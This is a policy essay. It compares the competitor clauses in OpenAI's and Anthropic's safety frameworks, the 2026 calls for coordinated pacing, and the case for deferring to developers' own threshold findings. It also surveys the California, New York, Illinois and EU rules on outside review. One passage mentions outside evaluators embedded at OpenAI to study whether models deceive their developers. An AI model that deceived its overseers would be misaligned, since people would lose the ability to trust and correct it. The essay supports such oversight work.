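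The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 has an appendix setting out when competitors' conduct would oblige Anthropic to do more. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever others did. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Two of the appendix's three scenarios concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated research. A model would cross that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if research automation had plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

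| Clause | What the company must find | What it then does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 | It can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | It may adjust its own requirements if it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledges the change publicly, keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to validate that claim |
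| Anthropic, "Anthropic in the lead" | It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | It requires a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delays development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic, "Competitors have strong safety measures" | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable frontier model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | It meets or exceeds those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and delays as needed until it does |
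| Anthropic, "General upleveling" | It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost or effort | It makes a significant effort to match or exceed it, but does not necessarily delay anything |

In every row, the same insiders who make the company's threshold determinations also judge its competitor. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer also decides how to interpret the policy. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its "best judgment". Each company therefore judges both what its own model can do and how well a rival has protected a model whose workings the rival keeps secret.

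OpenAI's clause lets it relax when a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic's appendix requires it to do more when rivals are careful or far behind. But another part of Anthropic's policy allows leniency through marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds relatively little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. If Anthropic relies on this argument while judging the industry-wide risk to be high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, the benefits it expects from continuing, and what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

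These conditions resemble the penalty that Rosendorff and Milner want attached to using an escape clause. A company that has to admit publicly that it is lowering its safeguards because of a rival will attract criticism, and one that needs its board's approval will face questions. OpenAI, however, also has an easier way out. Under section 4.2 of its framework, the advisory group already takes account of "the baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI does not have to acknowledge this publicly or prove that it remains the more careful company. At either company, the easiest way out is still to find that a model has not crossed the threshold, and a penalty for using the escape clause does nothing to discourage that.

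OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival offers some protection against a downward spiral. Suppose two developers adopt identical clauses and one is careless. The other may weaken its safeguards towards the careless developer's level but must keep them stronger. The careless developer cannot then cite the other as a reason to weaken its own further, because the other is still safer. A spiral between them could start only if each misjudged the other's safeguards and believed itself the safer of the two, which could easily happen when both keep the details secret. Both could also still weaken their safeguards towards the level of a third developer with no framework.

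Anthropic's appendix covers the case where Anthropic has a clear lead and the case where every serious competitor is demonstrably safe. It contains no commitment to delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for abandoning the earlier promise. In cases the appendix does not cover, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing. The commitment for a clear lead is also harder to trigger than to end. It begins only when Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, but it ends once Anthropic no longer believes that its lead is significant. That wording is closer to "it considers" than anything in OpenAI's definition of Critical.

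Experts disagreed about OpenAI's clause from the start. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the company would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, though it had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". Some specialists still praised OpenAI for publishing the update. Fortune's summary is blunter than the clause, which concerns the level of safeguards and does not treat a rival's release as enough to justify OpenAI's own. Still, the clause gives OpenAI a reason to weaken its safeguards when the public is already facing a badly protected model.

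### The case for conditional promises

Anthropic defends its change of policy as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others pressed ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world could end up less safe than if it had continued. On this view, an unconditional promise to stop would sacrifice the company's position without making anyone safer. It may even tempt rivals to press ahead, because they can rely on the careful company to hold back whatever they do.

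Reciprocity theory partly supports this argument. In Keohane's account, reciprocity depends on each side making its conduct conditional on the other's. A developer that promised restraint whatever its rivals did would give up its only means of influencing them. By publishing its conditions, a developer also lets rivals know what they would get in return for their own restraint. Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause temporarily if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

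If that statement is sincere, the prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong model. A developer that would rather slow down together with its rivals than race ahead while they slow down has an R above its T. It gains nothing by cheating and fears only that it will hold back alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Suppose that such a developer gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if it alone races, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. In a single round, holding back is the better choice whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do so too. The developer needs no threat of punishment to hold back, only enough evidence that its rival will do the same. Conditional promises and ways of verifying them would help provide that evidence.

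The developers' statements are weak evidence of which game they are in, because a company that intended to cheat would have good reason to claim the same preferences as one that intended to comply. Their willingness to accept inspection is better evidence, and the pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to embed outside evaluators count in their favour.

Both companies have also paused or delayed training without a deal. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, which Fortune (2026) called its first pause of AI development over safety concerns. Its own framework had committed it to stop at the Critical threshold. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and he presented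 his company's voluntary steps as experiments that it might not continue. So a developer can slow down alone for some weeks. It is less clear whether one could do so for a year, and Anthropic's refusal to promise this suggests that the company doubts it.

### The 2026 calls for coordinated pacing

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprinted with replies from the companies in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They argued that society may need the option to "buy time", but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government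 to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI development.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the letter asked for a way to slow down but did not demand its use yet. People who disagreed about whether a slowdown was already necessary could therefore both sign. A count on 28 July found 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its AI company DeepMind, or roughly 10, 3 and 2 per cent of their staff as estimated from LinkedIn. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Elon Musk's AI company was absent.

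Anthropic endorsed the letter outright and said its own research on self-improving AI systems pointed to the same need. OpenAI replied that acceleration might eventually become so great that the world would have to pace it, and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's involvement makes the letter weaker evidence that employees were pressuring their employers, but a better guide to what OpenAI was willing to support in public.

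In terms of the repeated game, the letter is an admission that dealings among the companies have not produced enough restraint. Its signatories asked a government to build the means of verifying a slower pace, which would raise q; they did not ask their employers to agree on one. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to begin with more transparency at home about training runs and internal use of models, since the public needs to observe the pace before it can decide on one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AI could destroy humanity, objected that the letter was "softpedaling". He argued that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed as widely about whether it would collapse.

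In September, Amodei wrote in his first essay on pacing that the industry had to slow the rate at which it improves its models' capabilities. Altman agreed within hours. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the communication scholar Karpf (2026) accepted Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He noted that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company has the most to gain from an agreement that everyone slow down, since the agreement would preserve its lead. Its proposal may be sincere, but rivals have reason to suspect it, and that suspicion makes reciprocity hard to start.

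Antitrust law is another obstacle that developers face and states do not. Governments may lawfully agree to limit what they produce and to punish whoever breaks the agreement, but competing companies that did the same could be forming a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even joint safety testing and information sharing. By 21 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had been sued over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The complaint's theory is that a slowdown could harm the companies' paying subscribers.

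American officials have shown little interest in an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with such an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, invited developers with a concrete concern to discuss it. The agencies' 2014 guidance already supports sharing technical information about cyber threats, but it may not cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) had a panel of contributors debate whether existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion. While this remains unsettled, a conditional policy that each company adopts by itself is probably legally safer than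 a joint promise, which may be one reason the clauses on competitors take that form.

On 30 November the companies turned more openly to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), by the Anthropic chief, set out principles for a law on frontier developers. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one, except for safety work, and regulators could block training or release. According to Diario TI's summary, he wants compulsion because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public. The main weakness of reciprocity among developers is that the other companies' only direct way to answer such a refusal in kind is to become more dangerous themselves. A regulator could instead fine the company or stop its training run.

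Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each further threshold. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, also reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because small companies cannot absorb the fixed costs of compliance as large ones can. The article reported no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

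## Why states are given deference, and whether companies have the same claim

If a legislature gave a court or regulator power over threshold determinations, developers would probably ask it to defer to their judgment, as governments ask international courts to defer to theirs. International courts often do, but their reasons depend heavily on what a government is and whom it acts for, so a company would have to make its own case for deference.

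Schill and Briese distinguish discretion from deference. A self-judging clause entitles a state to discretion, and a court that overrides that discretion exceeds its powers. Deference is restraint that a court chooses to show, and the court decides how far it extends.

One example of deference comes from Northern Ireland, where the authorities began interning suspected IRA members without trial in August 1971. The European Convention on Human Rights lets a state suspend some rights in a public emergency, but only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it does not say that the state decides what is required. Ireland argued that internment had failed and even increased the violence. In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights accepted internment, refusing to judge the policy in hindsight or to choose a wiser one. It reasoned that national authorities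 are "in a better position than the international judge" to assess an emergency because they deal with it every day.

A developer has the last word on its own framework, but no treaty partner granted it that discretion, and no court decided that it was trustworthy enough to deserve deference.

### Consent and accountability

Schill and Briese justify deference to states mainly by consent. A state that signs a treaty with a self-judging clause accepts the risk that its partners will use the clause and gains the right to use it too. They are more doubtful about self-judging terms that a state attaches to its commitments unilaterally, because no other government agreed to them.

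In 1957 Hersch Lauterpacht, a judge of the International Court of Justice, objected to terms that let a state judge its own obligations. France was suing Norway over loans from French bondholders, and France's acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction excluded any matter that the French government considered domestic. As Schill and Briese recount, Lauterpacht thought that a government bound only as far as it considers itself bound "has undertaken no obligation". He called the French text "a declaration of a political principle and purpose" and denied that it was a legal instrument.

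A safety framework is also written by one party alone. Lauterpacht's criticism fits it only in part, since OpenAI's thresholds describe capabilities in factual terms and so give a definite indication of when a duty begins. But a developer comes close to the French position if it alone applies those terms and can also replace them. Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework eleven days after the company announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level.

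The people a mistaken finding could harm have agreed to even less than Norway had. Customers at least accept terms of use, but someone who loses electricity because an attacker used the model against a power company may never have heard of the developer.

Another reason for deference is that governments answer to their citizens. A minister who neglects the country's defences can lose office, and many of the people harmed by the neglect can vote. Schill and Briese find a similar idea in domestic law, where courts leave decisions to government agencies partly because agencies are more directly accountable than judges to the people they serve. This reason has limits even for states. A trade ban can ruin foreign exporters who have no vote, and a dictatorship that joins the World Trade Organization gets the same security exception as a democracy.

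Developers have tried to make themselves accountable to some extent, through bodies such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the safety committee of OpenAI's board. These bodies may restrain executives who think too much about revenue, but the public does not elect their members.

### Knowledge and mandate

The international lawyer Robert Jennings wrote in 1958 that a government is the "sole trustee" of national security, and that an international court can have "no useful opinion" on it. He was claiming both that judges know too little and that the decision belongs to the government. These two claims matter differently for companies.

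International judges have not consistently accepted either claim to deference. When Hungary abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube and pleaded ecological necessity, the International Court of Justice held that a state is "not the sole judge" of whether the conditions for that plea exist, and examined them itself. It also gave the United States no leeway when Washington claimed self-defence for attacking Iranian oil platforms. Schill and Briese conclude from such cases that a sensitive subject does not by itself determine how strictly a court will review a decision. The European Court of Human Rights likewise found in the Northern Ireland case that the United Kingdom had violated the ban on ill-treating detainees, although it deferred to the government on internment.

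Domestic courts also vary how strictly they review decisions. According to Schill and Briese's survey, these courts review a decision lightly when it depends on specialised knowledge or a delicate balance of policies, and more strictly when it threatens people's basic rights. French courts apply "minimum" review to highly technical questions and "maximum" review to matters such as expropriation and the use of police powers. This practice supports both light and strict review of a threshold determination, which is highly technical but could contribute to thousands of deaths.

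The comparison with states still helps developers most on knowledge, since a company knows more about its unreleased model than any judge does. But judges often review experts' decisions without being experts themselves. In 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down a decision by the federal road safety agency to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency had doubted that automatic belts would save many lives, because drivers could detach them. The Court faulted it for never considering a rule that required airbags alone. Schill and Briese quote the test from that case, under which a court may reject a decision if the agency "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". A decision also fails if the agency's explanation contradicts its own evidence.

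A reviewer could ask OpenAI's advisory group the same questions without rerunning any tests. Did the group consider that attackers might give the model better tools than the testers did? Does its explanation account for the highest scores as well as the average? Schill and Briese recommend this kind of procedural review for self-judging clauses.

Companies have almost no claim to deference based on a public mandate. Judges hesitate to set a country's security policy because voters or a constitution gave that task to someone else. Nobody gave AI developers the task of deciding how much danger the public should face, so a court that reviewed a developer's finding would not be taking over a public official's role.

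### The fear that nobody would sign

Self-judging clauses help bring in governments that would otherwise stay out of a treaty, and one of Schill and Briese's examples suggests that such clauses need not ruin it. The 1958 New York Convention obliges states to enforce foreign arbitration awards but lets a country's authorities refuse if they find that enforcement would violate its public policy. Critics warned that the exception would become a loophole, but refusals have been rare, and most courts read the exception narrowly.

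Developers can make a similar argument. No law required OpenAI to publish its first framework in 2023. A company that expected outsiders to enforce every sentence would make fewer commitments or word them more vaguely. Anthropic replaced its unconditional promise in February 2026, which shows that a developer will withdraw a commitment it comes to see as too burdensome.

But a legislature can bind every developer that does business in its territory, whether or not the developer agrees, whereas a state can usually stay outside a treaty it dislikes. When OpenAI explained in May 2026 how its practices align with Californian and European rules, it said that its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond the law. The worry that companies will stay silent if outsiders judge them now applies mainly to those additional practices. Lawmakers could have outsiders judge the legally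 required part and leave the rest to the company. They would then have to write the required thresholds themselves, because a company that must have a framework but chooses its own thresholds can set them very high.

### What company and contract law allow

Courts leave many decisions to companies. Anthropic and the main OpenAI business are both registered in Delaware, whose courts apply the business judgment rule. Under this rule, a court presumes that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A shareholder who complains that the directors paid too much for a factory must show something like a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross carelessness before the court will consider what the factory was worth.

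The rule makes sense between those parties. Shareholders risk their money in the hope of profit, they can vote directors out or sell their shares, and they would suffer if directors avoided every venture that might lead to a lawsuit. None of this is true of a stranger the company injures. The stranger can sue the company for negligence, and a court decides what care the company owed.

Following common industry practice does not prove that a company took reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court considered two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm and had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held these owners liable because an entire trade may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer would likewise have difficulty defending lenient findings by showing that its rivals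 had made the same ones. But negligence claims usually come only after the damage is done, and a victim may be unable to prove which model an attacker used.

Shareholders can sometimes act on safety. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people, a shareholder sued the company's directors, saying the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2019. But the suit was over the company's losses, and any damages in such a case go to the company, not to the families of the dead.

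Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such companies must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Under Delaware's statute, however, this requirement does not create a duty to those people. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they normally need at least 2 per cent of the shares.

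Contract law has a closer parallel to the self-judging clause, since many contracts let one party decide something that affects the other. Renford Braganza, an engineer, disappeared from a BP tanker in the Atlantic in 2009. His contract provided a death benefit unless, "in the opinion of the Company", his death had resulted from his own wilful act. BP concluded that he had killed himself and refused to pay his widow. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled for her by three votes to two. The majority accepted that the contract left the finding to BP, but held that BP had to reach it rationally. BP had not done so, because its decision-maker had not taken into account that suicide is improbable enough to call for strong evidence.

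The majority drew on the test that British courts apply to public authorities, which Schill and Briese also include in their comparison. Schill and Briese left contract law out of their study but thought it might help to define good faith. American courts likewise imply a duty of good faith when a contract gives one side discretion, although they disagree on how far the words "sole discretion" can override that duty.

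BP had investigated the disappearance and was the first to decide, and the contract made its opinion decisive. The court still reviewed that opinion, but Mrs Braganza could sue because her husband's contract gave her a claim. The public has no contract with a developer. A large customer, such as a government department that buys AI services, could gain a claim by writing the developer's framework into a purchase agreement.

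### Value judgments and testable facts

A state that names its essential security interests is partly saying what its people value. One government may want to grow its own grain even if that makes bread more expensive, and no expert can prove that preference wrong. A WTO panel applied similar reasoning to public morals when Antigua challenged American restrictions on online gambling. The panel said that members should have some scope to define public morals according to "their own systems and scales of values", as Schill and Briese note.

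Whether a model can do something is a different kind of question, because outsiders with access to the model can test it. When OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical cyber level, it claimed that the model could work out new attacks on many well-defended systems largely by itself. Outsiders could set up isolated copies of well-protected software and see whether Astra produces working attacks. Two teams with opposite views on AI policy should agree on whether an attack worked.

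Once risks have been analysed, deciding how much risk to accept is a value judgment. OpenAI's governance framework has separate headings for analysing risks and for determining whether they are acceptable. A developer may be well placed to do the analysis, but it has a much weaker claim to decide what is acceptable, because it earns the revenue from a release while others bear most of the harm.

Judges defer to governments most readily on questions of value, but a company deserves the least deference on those questions. OpenAI's leaders accept a broad version of this point. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company thinks society should decide how far AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence.

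This distinction is less clear in practice. Testers can establish that a model broke into four of ten systems, but no experiment can settle what OpenAI means by "many" or "hardened". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also calls the lower threshold for cyber capability, High, "pretty vague" and points out that a model might help human attackers enormously before it automates their work. It adds that it is unclear how much assurance OpenAI's safeguards against misuse would have to provide. An outside body would have to settle these questions before it could use test results to judge a model or its safeguards, and that would require some value judgments.

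Test results can also be inconclusive. If a model makes 30 independent attempts to break into a well-protected system and fails every time, testers who want 95 per cent confidence cannot rule out a success rate of 9.5 per cent, because a model with that rate would fail all 30 attempts in about one test in twenty. An attacker who ran such a model 50 times would have a more than 99 per cent chance of breaking in at least once. After 30 failures, the testers would therefore still not know whether the model is harmless or very dangerous, and someone would have to decide what to do in the meantime.

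Some thresholds depend on facts that nobody can establish by running the model. OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement depends partly on whether AI has, for several months, let the company move from one generation of models to the next five times as fast as in 2024. To check this, an outsider would need the company's research records and an agreed definition of a generation.

An objective-looking number does not help either if nobody else can reproduce it. OpenAI wants to base future shared limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom reports that the company's published values come from its internal code and that third parties cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

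### Who should decide first, and who should decide last

The best case for letting developers judge their own obligations starts with their access to the model. They have it before anyone else, including versions without the safeguards that would make a released model refuse a dangerous task. They also know which tools make it perform better. An outside body starting from nothing would need weeks to learn what the company's staff already know.

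Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI tested Astra over a few days in August 2026, concluded one evening that it could not rule out Critical capability, and told the public the next day. It needed more than three weeks of further testing to conclude that Astra met the threshold. If OpenAI had needed an outsider's agreement before tightening security, the model would have stayed under weaker controls for longer.

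Secrecy is also a serious argument for deference. A test that finds Critical capability may leave behind working attacks on software that hospitals and banks rely on, and each additional person who holds them is another possible source of a leak. Biological tests that produce usable instructions for a weapon carry the same risk.

The general principle that nobody should be judge in their own cause weighs against deference, and Schill and Briese count it among the reasons why courts should keep their power to review. It matters even when the insiders who decide whether a model has reached a threshold are honest, because when the evidence is ambiguous, they can easily ask for one more test after a bad result and stop testing after a good one. An honest developer can also benefit from an independent finding, because outsiders have little reason to believe the developer's own.

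Independent judges have weaknesses too. Few people outside the companies can test these models well, and assessors who depend on a developer for access may hesitate to offend it. A government regulator could come under political pressure to clear a national champion, or to block a company that has fallen out of favour. These are reasons to choose the outside body carefully and perhaps to have more than one, but they do not make the developer impartial.

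The developers' arguments also support a right to make the first assessment, but not the final decision. A taxpayer knows more about her income than the tax office does, so she fills in the return, but the office can still audit it. Similarly, in the Northern Ireland judgment, the European Court of Human Rights said that the assessment falls to the state "in the first place", but added that governments do not have unlimited power and that their leeway is subject to European supervision.

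A developer can share its access with outsiders once it has made its own decision. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI's agreements with its outside assessors cover model checkpoints, source code and training data, but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged. Apollo Research is to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models deceive their developers. Outsiders could in principle work there on capability thresholds too.

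The same agreements show how a company might protect dangerous details while others check its conclusions. thezvi reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from Apollo's published reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI therefore keeps considerable control over what the public learns, though less over what the assessors know.

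States have accepted comparable arrangements for military secrets. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court lets a state withhold documents if disclosure would, "in the opinion of that State", harm its national security. The state and the Court must then look for another way to provide the information, such as a summary or a closed hearing. If the state still refuses, the judges may in some cases draw their own conclusion about the disputed fact. A regulator could similarly treat a model as over a threshold when its developer will not show the test results to anyone.

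Speed matters mainly when a developer decides to be more careful. A finding of "crossed" or "cannot rule it out" should take effect at once, and an outsider can examine it afterwards. A finding of "not crossed" is urgent only for commercial reasons, so the public loses little safety if the finding waits for a check. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty imposes a similar delay. Each state decides for itself whether to leave, but it must give three months' notice and describe the extraordinary events behind its decision. When North Korea gave notice in 1993, Schill and Briese recount, Russia, Britain and the United States questioned its reasons, and the Security Council urged it to reconsider. North Korea stayed in the treaty after talks with Washington, but withdrew ten years later.

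A final judge would still have to decide how much weight to give the developer's first finding. In the Northern Ireland case, the court assessed internment by what the authorities could know when they adopted it. That standard is fair for deciding whether a developer deserves blame, but poor for deciding which safeguards a model needs today, because new tools or better tests may have revealed abilities that nobody could have found earlier. A reviewer could accept that a company judged its evidence honestly in March and still require Critical safeguards in June.

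## What safety frameworks and laws say about outside checks on a developer's decision

Almost every law and policy on capability thresholds written by December 2026 leaves the developer to make both the initial and the final decision about whether its model has crossed one. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but let them choose their own thresholds. The European Union comes closest to having an outsider decide. Its executive, the European Commission, can reject a developer's assessment of its own model and fine the developer for ignoring its demands.

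| Text | Who decides first | Who may review | Standard | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer | Attorney General, by suing | Whether the developer followed its own framework and avoided materially misleading statements | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer | Attorney General, and a new state office | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
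| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer | A yearly independent auditor, and the Attorney General | Whether the developer substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks, including the duty to follow its own | $1 million, then $3 million (engrossed bill) | January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Developer, by notifying | European Commission | Whether the developer has shown that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
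| EU AI Act, safety duties and code of practice | Developer | European Commission, with independent experts if it wishes | Whether the developer assessed and reduced systemic risk | As above | As above |
| Anthropic's policy, section 3.6 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Outside reviewers whom Anthropic selects | Quality of the evidence, reasoning and redactions | None | February 2026 |
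| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Developer | Evaluators whom the developer admits | Whatever each agreement provides | None | Pledged in September 2026 |
| White House accord | Developer | An outside auditor and a board committee | The company's internal controls | None | Signed in September 2026 |

### A legal duty to follow one's own rules

SB 53 made the safety framework, previously voluntary, a legal requirement. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they assess models against those thresholds. A catastrophic risk is one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious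 injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Qualifying incidents include a model helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision.

California's law requires a company to describe its capability thresholds but does not set how capable a model must be to cross one, so a company that sets its thresholds very high can still meet the requirement. The company must also describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, but it does not have to use any. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators took part.

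Suppose a developer finds that a model falls below its threshold for cyberattacks and releases it, and California's Attorney General thinks the finding was wrong. He could claim that the company failed to comply with its framework, but his chances would depend on the framework's wording. If the framework requires stronger safeguards once a model has a certain ability, he can try to prove that the model had it. If it requires them once the company's advisory group decides that the model has the ability, the company can reply that it followed the framework because the group decided otherwise. The law thus gives developers a reason to write phrases like "it considers" into their frameworks.

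The Attorney General could also claim that the company misled the public when it announced its finding. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages it, and about compliance with the framework. It exempts any statement "made in good faith and ... reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest belief is no defence if the company reached it carelessly. This test is stricter than the review France faced over the Djibouti case file, and closer to the rationality that the UK Supreme Court demanded of BP.

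The exemption covers only statements, so on the face of the statute, a company that breaks its own framework cannot excuse itself by having meant well. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the exemption among several amendments that narrowed the bill, including one that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For the smallest company subject to the framework duty, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

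SB 53 covers some decisions that outsiders would otherwise never hear about. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. They are exempt from the state's public records law, so the state may learn that a company has judged an internal model safe enough to use, while rivals and researchers do not.

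It also matters which document the law covers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and leaves the statutory definitions to separate compliance documents. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for that purpose, and OpenAI has a similar Frontier Governance Framework. A company that departed from its voluntary policy could argue that it had still followed the framework the law requires. That argument would be weaker against the ban on misleading statements, which covers what a developer tells the public about catastrophic risk in any document.

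The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have applied that standard regardless of the developer's own framework. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended version dropped the ban and followed California's approach, but added an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

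### What Illinois auditors will check

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. A law firm summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes it as the third state law built on the same template. Its main addition is a yearly audit requirement, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the first in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but the duties to have a framework and to commission an audit begin a year later.

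Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

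The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's rules on frameworks, and describes and explains any material deviation. In the report, the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

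An auditor could therefore find that a company skipped a test its framework requires, or that its advisory group never saw a worrying result. Judge Keith wanted to examine France's refusal in much the same way. But an auditor who finds the procedure sound has no clear mandate to declare the conclusion wrong. The Act refers the auditor to "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants have developed over decades for financial statements, but no comparable standards exist yet for judging whether a model can design a pathogen.

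A yearly audit also comes late for an industry that releases models every few months. An auditor may find in March 2029 that a company misapplied its own rules to a model it released the previous summer. The finding could still embarrass the company and give the Attorney General evidence for a lawsuit. The version of the bill that the Illinois General Assembly engrossed before final passage let only the Attorney General sue for penalties, including against a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

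None of the three state laws gives an official or auditor the power to reverse a developer's finding or to hold back a model because of what it can do.

### How the European Union shifts the burden

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly models that are at least as capable as the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is this capable once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the American laws. Article 52 sets out the procedure that follows.

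A company that plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or the company learns that it will. Companies budget their computing power in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends.

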